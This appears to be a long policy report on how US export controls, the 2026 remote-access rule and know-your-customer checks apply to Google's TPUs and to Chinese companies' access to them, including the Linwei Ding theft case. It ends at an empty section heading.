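In November 2023, BIS began requiring a license to export controlled chips to any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, another Group D:5 country or Macau. Without this rule, a Chinese company could easily avoid export controls by ordering chips through a subsidiary in another country.

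Later changes put that requirement in doubt. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the new system. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, since it was now part of a rule that BIS wasn't enforcing.

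The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, states that the license requirement still applies everywhere outside the United States. A company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is in Beijing needs a license for an Ironwood, just as its parent does. However, BIS said that "until further notice" genuine data-center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

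Together, the requirement and the January exception would give a Chinese company a better legal chance of getting older TPUs for a data center at home than for one abroad. A company that wants H200-class chips for a data center in Shanghai can get case-by-case review, but BIS presumes denial if the data center is in Malaysia, because the exception covers only users located in China or Macau.

The headquarters test depends on the seller knowing who ultimately owns the buyer. Google knows its large direct customers well, but a reseller or a new cloud company may know less about its customers. The guidance also covers only deliveries outside the United States, so it doesn't apply to a TPU delivered to a Chinese-owned data center in Texas, although other rules might.

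The November 2026 rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the headquarters requirement as part of the existing law, to which BIS added controls on renting chips from data centers abroad. Morrison Foerster's list of the November rule's main changes doesn't mention the January policy on sales to China, which suggests that the policy is still in force.

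### Law or business choice

For most of the TPU's history, Google did not sell the chips to companies in any country, including the United States. It had been making TPUs for years when BIS first imposed controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, so the controls added a second barrier to Chinese purchases.

US export controls and Google's shortage of chips are each enough to keep new TPUs out of China. If BIS dropped its controls, Google would still be short of chips, so few TPUs would reach China in the near term. If Google had plenty of spare chips but the law stayed the same, it would still need a license for every Ironwood, and BIS would probably refuse. The legal barrier is weaker for Trillium and the v5p, since BIS no longer presumes denial once an exporter meets the conditions.

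BIS could end the legal barrier quickly. Congress exempted BIS's export rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments first, and the January change took effect on the day it appeared in the *Federal Register*. To bring Ironwood within case-by-case review, BIS would only have to raise the two ceilings above Ironwood's figures of 36,912 and 7,380. The government kept chips of the H200's class under presumed denial until it changed its policy, and it could make a similar change for Ironwood once newer chips have far surpassed it.

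Google might reverse its business choice if, for example, its shortage eases or it wants to sell older chips as it replaces them. Sundar Pichai was talking about sales in general when he said Google's own needs come first, so his remark doesn't show whether Google would turn down a lawful order from China.

The newer owners matter more, because they can resell their TPUs even if Google would rather they didn't, unless their contracts with Google forbid it. US law still applies to resale, but it does little to stop an owner who is willing to break it.

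As Google sells more TPUs to outside customers, keeping them out of China depends more on enforcement. Until recently, a smuggler would have had to take a TPU from one of Google's buildings. Smugglers had far more opportunities to get GPUs, because Nvidia sells them to many companies that can resell them.

The evidence that no TPUs have reached China is indirect. Anthropic, Oracle and Crux AI are American, but Alphabet hasn't named its first on-site customers, and a smuggled or resold chip wouldn't appear in Google's accounts as a Chinese sale. It is safer to say that Google's way of doing business has given TPUs few routes into China. Showing that China has none would require evidence from customs cases, resale markets and Chinese data centers.

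### The theft of TPU secrets

Knowledge of how to build a TPU could have reached China even if no TPU ever has. The October 2023 US rule requires a license to send China the technology for developing or producing 3A090 chips, as well as software specially designed for that purpose. Google couldn't lawfully license the Ironwood design to a Chinese company without permission from BIS, but an employee with access to the files is harder to control.

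Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he began copying confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. The files covered TPU chips and systems, Google's GPU systems, a custom networking component, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer. He downloaded the material to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company.

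Accounts of how much material was involved differ because prosecutors expanded the case over time. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports more than 500 files, while a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

Rongshu, a young technology company in China, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and he took part in its investor meetings. In 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop systems for training large AI models. Mint quotes a Zhisuan document that described experience with Google's platform of ten thousand accelerators and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as though he was at work.

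In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented the verdict as a finding that he had acted for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that on August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out part of the conviction. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The seven trade-secret convictions remained.

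In that ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Less than two weeks later, at the sentencing on September 1, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". He sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding also has to pay Google's losses of about $189,000 and a fine. The fine is $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, and $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026).

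The case is strong evidence that one engineer could take TPU secrets out of Google over many months, but weak evidence that China gained a TPU from them. Prosecutors didn't need to prove that anyone had built a chip from the files, and companies often promise investors more than they can deliver. The case also shows that having few companies hold TPUs does not protect against a leak from inside one of them.

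### What a Chinese company could do with the design

Someone with a chip's design still needs a factory to make the chip. For many advanced designs, BIS requires the factory to presume that the chip falls under 3A090.a and is meant for data centers, unless the designer is on an approved list. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule narrowed the ways a factory can overcome this presumption, depending on where the designer or its ultimate parent is located. A Chinese company with a copied TPU design would therefore find it hard to have the chip made abroad. It would have to rely on Chinese factories, and US controls restrict the chipmaking equipment they can buy.

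The software that coordinates a large cluster is easier to reuse, since an engineer can adapt its ideas to whatever chips are available. Zhisuan's document referred to a "computational power platform", not to a new chip. Know-how about keeping ten thousand accelerators working together could help a company that uses Nvidia GPUs or Chinese accelerators, and customs inspections cannot detect it.

Copying is also hard to distinguish from independent work. The principle of the systolic array is public, and Google has published a good deal about how its pods work. Huawei's Ascend accelerators, like Nvidia's data-center GPUs, have dedicated units for multiplying matrices. That alone doesn't show that Huawei copied Google, because any company building chips for neural networks has reason to speed up matrix multiplication. Evidence of copying would have to come from details that Google hasn't published,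 such as the layout of a chip or the inner workings of its networking software.

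## Renting TPUs from outside the United States

A Chinese company can use TPUs without having any in China. Google rents out TPUs over the network, so an engineer in Beijing could send a training job to a data center in another country and download the finished model. Controls on shipments to China don't prevent this, because no chip enters the country. Even if there are no TPUs in China, Chinese companies may be using them elsewhere.

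That gap matters more for TPUs than for GPUs in one respect. Until this year, companies could buy GPUs but only rent TPUs, so any lawful Chinese use of TPUs was probably through renting. In *Behind Google's TPU Ground War to Lure Nvidia's Most Loyal Customers*, Efrati, Perloff and Liu describe the sales drive that changed this.

### Why BIS did not treat renting as an export

BIS said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that renting out computing power is not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An export happens when goods, software or technical information leave the country, and someone who rents computing power receives none of these. The provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", according to BIS guidance quoted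 in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS took a similar view of programs running on American servers. A foreigner could use one without an export, as long as he couldn't download the code and received no license key or controlled technology.

The 2009 opinion came more than 13 years before the first controls on advanced AI chips. Once those controls existed, the opinion meant that a Chinese company that could not buy top Nvidia chips could still rent thousands of them in a neighboring country.

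TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* reported in March 2026 that ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, was getting access to a large cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Aolani, a Malaysian cloud operator. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an interview from January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that Malaysia was adding around three gigawatts of data-center capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought ByteDance and other Chinese companies accounted for a lot of it.

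### Chinese customers of Google Cloud

EqualOcean reports that ByteDance's TikTok agreed in May 2019 to buy more than $800 million of services from Google Cloud over three years. Google confirmed that TikTok was a customer and used its cloud in the United States, but didn't discuss the terms. The agreement is weak evidence about AI chips because a video app needs a great deal of ordinary storage and computing, and the contract, if it ran its full term, ended months before the first chip controls.

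The Information reported that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were both offering Chinese companies, including AI startups, remote access to AI chips in data centers outside China. The companies couldn't lawfully import these chips, which were Nvidia's rather than Google's TPUs.

The 2025 interview is the best evidence that the business was large. Patel called ByteDance "a top customer at Oracle, Google, and several other clouds" while explaining how Chinese firms were still getting GPUs. He didn't mention TPUs in that remark, and ByteDance could have been one of Google's biggest customers without renting any.

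Ant Group's reported help with the SGLang-Jax engine is one indirect sign that Chinese engineers have worked on TPUs. Developing such an engine normally requires testing it on the hardware, and at the time renting from Google Cloud was almost the only way to get access. But Ant's partners may have run the tests, and a handful of chips would have been enough. This suggests that Chinese engineers have used TPUs on a small scale at most, and it is not evidence of a large training run.

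Chinese firms also had reasons to choose GPUs. Their existing code ran on Nvidia's software, and several clouds in Southeast Asia offered Nvidia chips, while using TPUs meant relying on a single supplier. Google's recent work on PyTorch support weakens the first reason, and new TPU clouds weaken the second. The lack of reports of Chinese companies training on TPUs is therefore a poor guide to whether they would do so if the law allowed it.

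### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this gap with an interim final rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, although BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027. BIS (2026) announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". WilmerHale takes the announcement as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

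A new section of the export regulations, 744.24, covers renting. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, reexports it (ships it from one foreign country to another) or transfers it within a foreign country needs a license if they have "knowledge" that it is going to a data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to restricted companies. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' TPP values. Restricted companies are those covered by the headquarters test BIS already applies to chip exports, such as a Chinese firm or its subsidiary in Singapore. BIS decides applications case by case, and exporters can't use the usual license exceptions.

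Controls on shipments normally apply once, when a chip moves. Section 744.24 also applies later, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as a new transfer, even if the chip stays in the same rack. If a data center in Japan lawfully imports TPUs for local customers and later rents enough of them to a Chinese company, its owner or operator then needs a license, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips.

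An exporter has to find out how a foreign data center checks its customers, including whether anyone in China or another restricted country owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS presumes that the exporter has "knowledge" of a prohibited use if the data center can't or won't provide enough information. The exporter can resolve the doubt before shipping.

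BIS also extended the requirement to computing that a data center provides "for" a restricted company through someone else. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) lists the cases in the rule's preamble: the data center's customer may be training a model for a Chinese company, taking part in that training, or providing models to the company. The last case is by far the hardest to measure. For example, BIS hasn't explained how much of a Singaporean software firm's computing counts toward the 12 million if the firm runs a chatbot on rented TPUs and a tenth of its users work for Chinese companies.

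A provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing over several sites. BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", meaning separate sites whose network lets them share resources, balance work and replicate data as one. Google would struggle to argue that its data centers aren't linked, since it advertises software that can spread one training job over more than a million chips. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies with several sites consider separating the computing that serves restricted customers from the rest. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that BIS hasn't clearly settled whether an operator must add together its sales to different restricted customers. If it must, a cloud company could need a license because of ten small Chinese customers, even if none of them comes near the limit.

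The one exception is for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. The computing must serve these systems exclusively, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. According to WilmerHale, a system designed or used to generate new content doesn't qualify. Recommendation is a realistic use for TPUs, since Meta runs such systems on them. A Chinese shopping app could therefore rent a large number of TPUs abroad to rank its products, but it would lose the exception if the same system also wrote the product descriptions.

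Data centers that provided restricted companies with a "significant volume" of computing before BIS published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer puts the deadline at February 17, 2027, and stresses that operators must have the license by then, not just have applied for it. BIS doesn't define "significant volume", though WilmerHale thinks it probably means the same 12 million.

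### How many TPUs make 12 million

The limit is the same for every brand of chip, but the number of chips it allows varies greatly. A customer with 325 Ironwoods has an aggregate TPP of 11,996,400, just under the limit, and one more chip would exceed it. The TPP values below for the newest TPUs come from Google's 4-bit speeds, and the value for Nvidia's H100, a GPU introduced in 2022, is rounded.

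| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| TPU v5p | 7,344 | 1,634 |
| Trillium | 14,688 | 817 |
| Nvidia H100 | about 16,000 | about 750 |
| Ironwood | 36,912 | 326 |
| TPU 8i | about 40,400 | about 300 |
| TPU 8t | about 50,400 | about 240 |

Five Ironwood racks of 64 chips each stay under the limit, and a sixth exceeds it. A full Ironwood pod of 9,216 chips has a TPP of about 340 million, more than 28 times the limit. WilmerHale calls the limit notably low and notes that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much in low-volume orders without a license.

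A Chinese company renting 325 Ironwoods would need more than four years to train a model with 10^26 operations, even if the chips always ran at their peak. Together the chips have about 12 million TPP, which is 750 quadrillion operations per second at 16 bits. A full pod could do the same training in about 54 days. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, the government would have controlled the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Lennart Heim, one of the experts in the ChinaTalk interview, said in January 2025 that no model in the public domain had yet passed that mark. The 12 million TPP threshold therefore keeps a customer well short of frontier training at any one provider.

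A limit on each provider does much less to restrict the use of finished models than to restrict training. A company can divide its users among ten unconnected clouds and rent 300 Ironwoods from each. A training run is hard to divide this way because its chips have to exchange data constantly, but different users' chatbot sessions can run separately. BIS named both the training and the "running" of advanced models among the uses it wanted to prevent.

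TPP measures speed, so the limit as written appears to ignore how long the chips are rented. Renting 400 Ironwoods for an afternoon would exceed it, but renting 300 for a year would not, even though the year's rental provides more than a thousand times as much computing. At the $1.60 an hour that Patel and colleagues estimate Anthropic pays per chip, 325 chips would cost about $4.6 million a year, which a startup could easily afford.

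Staying below 12 million TPP isn't necessarily safe. The older headquarters requirement, in section 744.23, applies to chips exported "for" a restricted company. BIS now maintains that this always covered a data center where such a company bought the chips or remotely used more than half of the computing. If a site with 400 Ironwoods rents 201 of them to a Chinese firm, the firm has about 7.4 million TPP, far under the new limit. But it is the main user, so on BIS's reading whoever exported the chips for it needed a license. BIS advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about past deployments "contestable", understandably, since many companies had relied on the agency's published view that renting was not an export.

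### A Google data center in Singapore

Suppose Google runs Ironwoods in its own data center in Singapore, and a company headquartered in Shanghai wants to rent 1,000 of them.

Google first has to get the chips into the country. The November rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there too high. (Holland & Knight lists a license requirement for the United Arab Emirates too, with an exception for approved entities. BIS's own summary doesn't include it among the new countries, perhaps because the Emirates were already in one of the older groups that need licenses.)

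Google doesn't need this license for chips it sends to itself. BIS exempts shipments to recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, provided the exporter files monthly reports. According to the National Law Review (2026), each report must give the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. BIS will therefore receive a count of TPUs shipped to these five countries, a kind of figure that neither Google nor Broadcom publishes. This reporting requirement doesn't cover Google's data centers in the Netherlands and Japan.

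The exemption covers only the delivery. It doesn't help Google rent the chips to the Shanghai company, because 1,000 Ironwoods have a TPP of almost 37 million, three times the limit in section 744.24. WilmerHale finds no exception in that section for data centers that American companies operate. Google would need a license, just as a Singaporean operator would. If the customer was already renting that many chips before November 19, Google must have its license by February 17 or stop renting them out, unless the chips run only a recommender system.

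Google could still offer the company up to 325 Ironwoods without a license under section 744.24, as long as the company has no others at linked sites and Google doesn't have to count other Chinese customers toward the same limit. Google can enforce such a cap immediately in its own data center, but it may not know that a customer registered in Dubai belongs to a group in Shenzhen.

### The same customer served from the United States

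If Google moves the Shanghai company's work from Singapore to Iowa, section 744.24 probably doesn't apply.

The license requirement applies only to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. A TPU that Google installs in Iowa has not gone to a foreign country. Assigning that chip to a Chinese customer is not an in-country transfer either, because the export regulations define that as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country.

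Lawyers' descriptions mostly agree with this reading. WilmerHale describes a license for hardware sent "to any foreign country", and Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes a control on operators at "non-U.S. data centers". BIS's announcement also describes the target as data centers "in third countries", which would exclude both China and the United States.

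Some of the wording suggests otherwise. In the rule's preamble, BIS refers to data centers "wherever located", and Holland & Knight and A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describe the control as covering data centers in any country or jurisdiction. These phrases most likely mean that no foreign country is exempt, because an exporter must still send a chip abroad before the requirement applies. If that is right, the 2009 opinion still governs rentals of chips located in the United States. Wiley's lawyers agree that the new rule narrows the old position but does not completely reverse it.

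Linked data centers complicate the answer. If the Shanghai company rents 100 Ironwoods in Singapore and 300 in Iowa, and Google's network joins the two sites, the company has access to 400 chips. BIS could argue that the Singapore chips are part of a linked group above the limit. Its argument would be weaker if all the chips were in the United States.

The Information reported that ByteDance had rented Nvidia H100s in the United States from Oracle to train its models, according to *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, and other Chinese companies are reportedly using virtual GPU* (Yang, 2024). ByteDance could lawfully do the same with TPUs today, unless another restriction applies to it.

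Treating sites in the United States differently from sites abroad is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the rule. BIS worries that Chinese companies will train models that help with weapons or cyberattacks, and a model trained in Iowa is as dangerous as one trained in Singapore. The better argument for the difference is that American officials have jurisdiction over a site in Iowa, so they can demand its records or order it to stop a job without asking another government. But they first need to know that a Chinese company is using the site, which depends on what American cloud providers must find out about their customers.

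### A foreign neocloud that owns TPUs

The rule has its widest effect on companies such as Aolani, which own their chips, are headquartered abroad and rent to customers across a region. Few of them have TPUs yet, but 财联社 reported on December 2 that Google expects to reach agreements with more outside distributors to sell its TPUs (*谷歌基础设施负责人：公司预计将建立更多合作伙伴关系来销售其TPU芯片*, 2026).

If a Malaysian neocloud orders 2,000 Ironwoods, the seller needs a license to ship them because the buyer isn't American. BIS looks at the effect on national security, how well Malaysia enforces its own export controls and how closely it works with American officials. The seller must also ask how the neocloud checks its customers, and if the answers are inadequate, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use.

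If the same neocloud were in Norway, the five-country license would not apply, but the seller would still have to ask about the neocloud's customers. When a sale goes ahead without a license, the seller also has to tell the buyer that later renting to restricted companies above the limit would need BIS's permission. Building the TPUs into servers of its own design wouldn't exempt the neocloud. Foreign goods with only a small share of controlled American parts often fall outside US export rules, but BIS has ruled out that exemption for anyone who knows of the prohibited use.

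After delivery, the neocloud is responsible for compliance. If it rents 326 of its 2,000 chips to a Chinese company, it has made a transfer that needs a license, and the seller has done nothing wrong. The neocloud also has to watch for customers who resell access. When a company in Kuala Lumpur rents 500 chips and uses them to train a model for a client in Hangzhou, that counts as a restricted use if the neocloud knows about it.

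Enforcing this against a company with no American staff or property is harder than enforcing it against Google. BIS can refuse future licenses or put the operator on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that need a license to receive American goods. It has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter export rules. These penalties matter much less to an operator that already has the chips it needs than to one that wants to buy more.

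TPUs give BIS a small advantage in this case, because their owners depend on Google for many parts and updates, and exporting covered parts and software can require a license. A neocloud with GPUs may be able to buy replacements from other owners. This advantage will shrink as more TPUs reach neoclouds and some are resold.

### Whether BIS has the authority

BIS regulates exports under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a court may have to decide whether that law covers renting out a computer in Singapore. According to WilmerHale, the rule appears to expand BIS's powers because it places conditions on a service that foreign companies provide abroad.

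BIS's own behavior is the best evidence that it doesn't already have the power to restrict cloud access to AI chips. It maintained for years that its regulations didn't cover this service, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let the government restrict foreign adversaries' access to AI chips through cloud computing. BIS would have had less reason to support the bill if it already had that power. The bill has had some support from both parties but hasn't become law. If it doesn't pass in the remaining weeks of this Congress, its sponsors will have to start again in January 2027.

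The government's best defense is that section 744.24 regulates chips. Export law has long let BIS restrict what foreign buyers do with American goods after delivery, and a license to ship a chip can depend on who will use it. On this view, BIS changed only the list of forbidden uses. The defense works well for new shipments, because a seller that sends TPUs abroad is plainly exporting them and BIS can ask what they are for.

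BIS's position is harder to defend for a chip that has been in the same building for two years, because BIS has to call the arrival of a new remote customer a "transfer" of the machine, even though the operator still holds and runs it. The 90-day deadline is even harder to defend, because it applies to operators who may not have changed anything. WilmerHale notes that BIS didn't identify which prohibition the licenses would provide relief from. This difficulty may explain why the stated penalty is "future export restrictions", since BIS can certainly refuse to license the next shipment.

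Google has less to gain from a court challenge than a small cloud company would, especially one that has finished buying chips. Even if a court struck out the conditions on existing chips, Google would keep sending new TPUs to its foreign data centers, and for each shipment it would have to consider whether Chinese companies would use them.

Policy could also change without a court ruling. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the president has commented on possible restrictions on American companies operating data centers abroad, though it isn't clear what he intends. If such restrictions led Google to move its foreign TPUs to the United States, its Chinese customers could still rent them there, where section 744.24 probably wouldn't apply.

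## Checking who uses the chips

American officials can order a data center in Iowa to stop a Chinese company's training run, but first they have to know that the company is there. The operator is the likeliest source of that information, since it signs the contract and sends the bills. The claim that TPU users are easier to check builds on this in four steps:

1. A company that sells chips deals with the buyer mainly at the time of sale, while a company that rents them out deals with the customer for as long as the rental lasts.
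2. An operator can therefore identify its customers, measure what they use and cut them off.
3. Google operates most TPUs.
4. One company's checks can therefore cover most TPU users, whereas Nvidia's chips sit in many clouds and private data centers.

A cloud company that owns only GPUs gets the same advantages from renting them out. TPUs differ because Google runs most of them itself, though that share is falling as Google sells TPUs to outside data centers.

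### From a proposal to a stalled rule

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to establish who their clients are and who owns them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government impose similar duties on companies that rent out large amounts of compute. They argued that a cloud company can limit or end a customer's access at any time, while an exporter can't take a chip back or control its use. Cloud companies also bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out how much computation a customer has bought without looking at its data.

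Egan and Heim suggested starting the checks at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Above that level, a cloud company would check the customer's registration, directors and owners, ask what the compute was for, and look into anyone the customer was re-renting it to. It would watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose and report customers with warning signs, such as unexplained funding or large data transfers to a country of concern.

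*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a larger role for cloud companies. Besides keeping records and checking customers, the companies would help protect models from theft and enforce the government's rules. For example, a cloud company could refuse to supply the chips for a very large training run until the developer proved it had notified the government.

The Biden administration's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained models of that size. Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed rules based on that order and a January 2021 order about foreign cyberattacks. The rules would have required American cloud companies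 to verify the identity of all their foreign customers.

According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the companies would have needed government approval for their identification programs and would have had to undergo internal and outside audits. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb explained that the Commerce Department could also have ordered them to limit or close accounts used by particular foreign hackers, and could have exempted companies with good safeguards against abuse.

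The industry mainly objected to the proposal's breadth, which covered services with no connection to AI training, such as domain name lookups. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association for internet infrastructure companies, argued that the scope was incoherent and that the proposal ignored what cloud companies can know about their customers in practice. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported the goal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the methods wouldn't work.

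The rule appears never to have become final. The AI policy database AGORA still listed it as a proposal in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 order (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*), which removed the basis for reporting foreign training runs. The identity checks also rested on the 2021 order, so the revocation alone doesn't explain why they stalled.

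The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the closest thing now in force to Egan and Heim's scheme, but it works through export licenses. It does not cover data centers in the United States or customers without ties to an embargoed country. It also counts the speed of the chips a customer can use, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to count total operations. Inside the United States, cloud companies therefore largely decide for themselves how far to investigate their customers, though sanctions law forbids them to deal with listed people and companies.

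Banking history suggests that legal duties achieve little unless regulators enforce them. Egan and Heim write that American regulators didn't enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985.

### What an operator can see

An operator learns a good deal about a customer without opening the customer's files. The table below follows Heim and colleagues, who interviewed cloud companies and read their policies, except for the line on ownership, which draws on Egan and Heim.

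| Information | What it reveals about a large training run | How easily a customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, login locations | Who claims to be renting the chips | Fairly easily |
| Ownership records | Who controls the customer | With shell companies |
| Number and type of chips, and how they connect | Whether the customer could carry out such a run | Almost impossible |
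| Hours of use | The most computation the run could have used | Almost impossible |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and roughly at what | Possible, but costly |
| Traffic between chips | Which chips share a job, and what kind of job it is | Possible, but often costly |
| Code and data | What the customer is training | Operators don't normally see it |

A customer can give a false address, connect through a server in another country and pay from a respectable-looking bank account. Heim and colleagues add that AI tools can already generate plausible fake identity documents. Thorough checks are still practical for very large customers because there are few of them. Operators can use the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to risky clients, which can include commissioning intelligence reports on a company's owners.

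Chips and hours are much better evidence, because a customer who understates them gets less computing. Together they set an upper limit:

maximum operations = number of chips × peak speed × seconds of use

A customer who rents a full Ironwood pod for 30 days can run at most about 5.5 × 10^25 operations, because each of the pod's 9,216 chips peaks at 2,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Real jobs run well below the peak. At 34% of peak, which Heim and colleagues assume in one example, the total is about 1.9 × 10^25. Both totals are above the 10^25 operations at which the European Union's strictest rules for AI models begin, and below the 10^26 threshold in the revoked American order.

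The bill therefore shows that the customer could have trained one very large model, but the same hours could have gone into training twenty small models or running a busy chatbot.

Total operations can also mislead if a developer trains a model for two weeks at one cloud company, then copies the half-finished model to another and completes it there, because each company sees only part of the run. Heim and colleagues recommend also tracking how many operations per second a customer can perform, because thousands of connected chips stand out even if the customer leaves early. They also argue that splitting a run gets harder as models grow. If the reporting threshold is just above the largest current models and the next generation needs ten times as much computation, a developer would have to divide the run among about ten providers to stay under the threshold at each.

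Power draw helps show what the chips are doing. A training run typically keeps its chips at a fairly constant load for weeks, while the load from serving a finished model rises and falls with user demand. The amount of power used also helps identify large training runs. Ansari reports that BLOOM, a large open model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. A full Ironwood pod, at more than a kilowatt per chip including cooling, draws over 9 megawatts and would use about 60 times as much energy a day. But weather simulations and other scientific computing also draw steady power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises a false alarm.

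Network traffic is a more specific sign of how chips are being used. Chips that are training a model together exchange data constantly and in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. Google has an advantage because customers rent TPUs in slices, so it knows which chips can work together before a job starts. Heim and colleagues note that a cloud company keeps control of its network even when it gives a customer a whole machine and runs none of its own software on it.

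An operator can feed all these signals into a program that classifies jobs. In one study that Heim and colleagues cite, such a program distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy. The researchers had mostly generated the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify. Even 95% accuracy could be too low, because if a cloud company ran 10,000 jobs and ten of them were reportable, a 5% error rate in each direction would produce about 500 false alarms, and only about one alarm in fifty would be real. An operator would do better to pick out the few customers with enough chips to run a reportable job and look closely at those.

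A customer who wants to hide a training run can also change its pattern, for example by leaving chips partly idle. Heim and colleagues expect this to be expensive, since a single frontier run can cost tens of millions of dollars and wasted capacity adds to that. They also warn that the patterns will change as training methods do. In reinforcement learning, for example, a model generates many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Generating the attempts is the same work as serving a finished model, so the run may look less like training.

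An operator can't tell from power use, traffic or any other signal whether a customer's training data includes virus genomes or whether the developer has run safety tests. Cloud companies generally promise not to look at customers' code and data unless the law requires it or they need to fix a fault.

### Google and the sellers of Nvidia systems

Google doesn't appear to collect more about its customers than clouds that rent out GPUs. Heim and colleagues drew on the privacy policies of Google Cloud, Amazon, Microsoft and three smaller providers (CoreWeave, Lambda and Fluidstack) and found that providers typically collect the same kinds of information, including payment details, tax numbers and login locations. These policies describe what a company may collect but don't commit it to verifying the information. In 2023, Egan and Heim noted that no American cloud company had to verify customers'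 identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Any of these companies can also suspend an account, which Heim and colleagues describe as common practice.

A server maker or distributor that sells Nvidia systems is in a weaker position to check how they are used. It knows who paid, how many machines it sold and where they went. After the sale, it hears from the buyer when a machine breaks or the buyer wants more, but it never learns what jobs the machines run. The same is true of Google and Broadcom when they sell TPUs.

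The November rule narrows this gap for data centers abroad because it requires sellers to examine how operators check their customers. According to the National Law Review (2026), these checks must cover ownership so that Chinese companies can't escape the rule through restructurings and spinoffs. A thorough seller has good information about the data center on the day of sale, but it can go out of date within weeks, while an operator can update its own every month.

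Google is better placed than any GPU cloud to detect a training run spread over several data centers. Heim and colleagues consider this fairly easy when one company runs all the data centers, because it can see all its own sites. Detection is much harder across companies, which would have to share sensitive information about customers and might break antitrust law by doing so. A developer with software written for GPUs can divide its work among dozens of clouds, but one that depends on TPUs has had little choice except Google, so Google could see the whole run. From 2027, that developer will also be able to get TPUs from Oracle and Crux AI.

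### Customers who are hard to check

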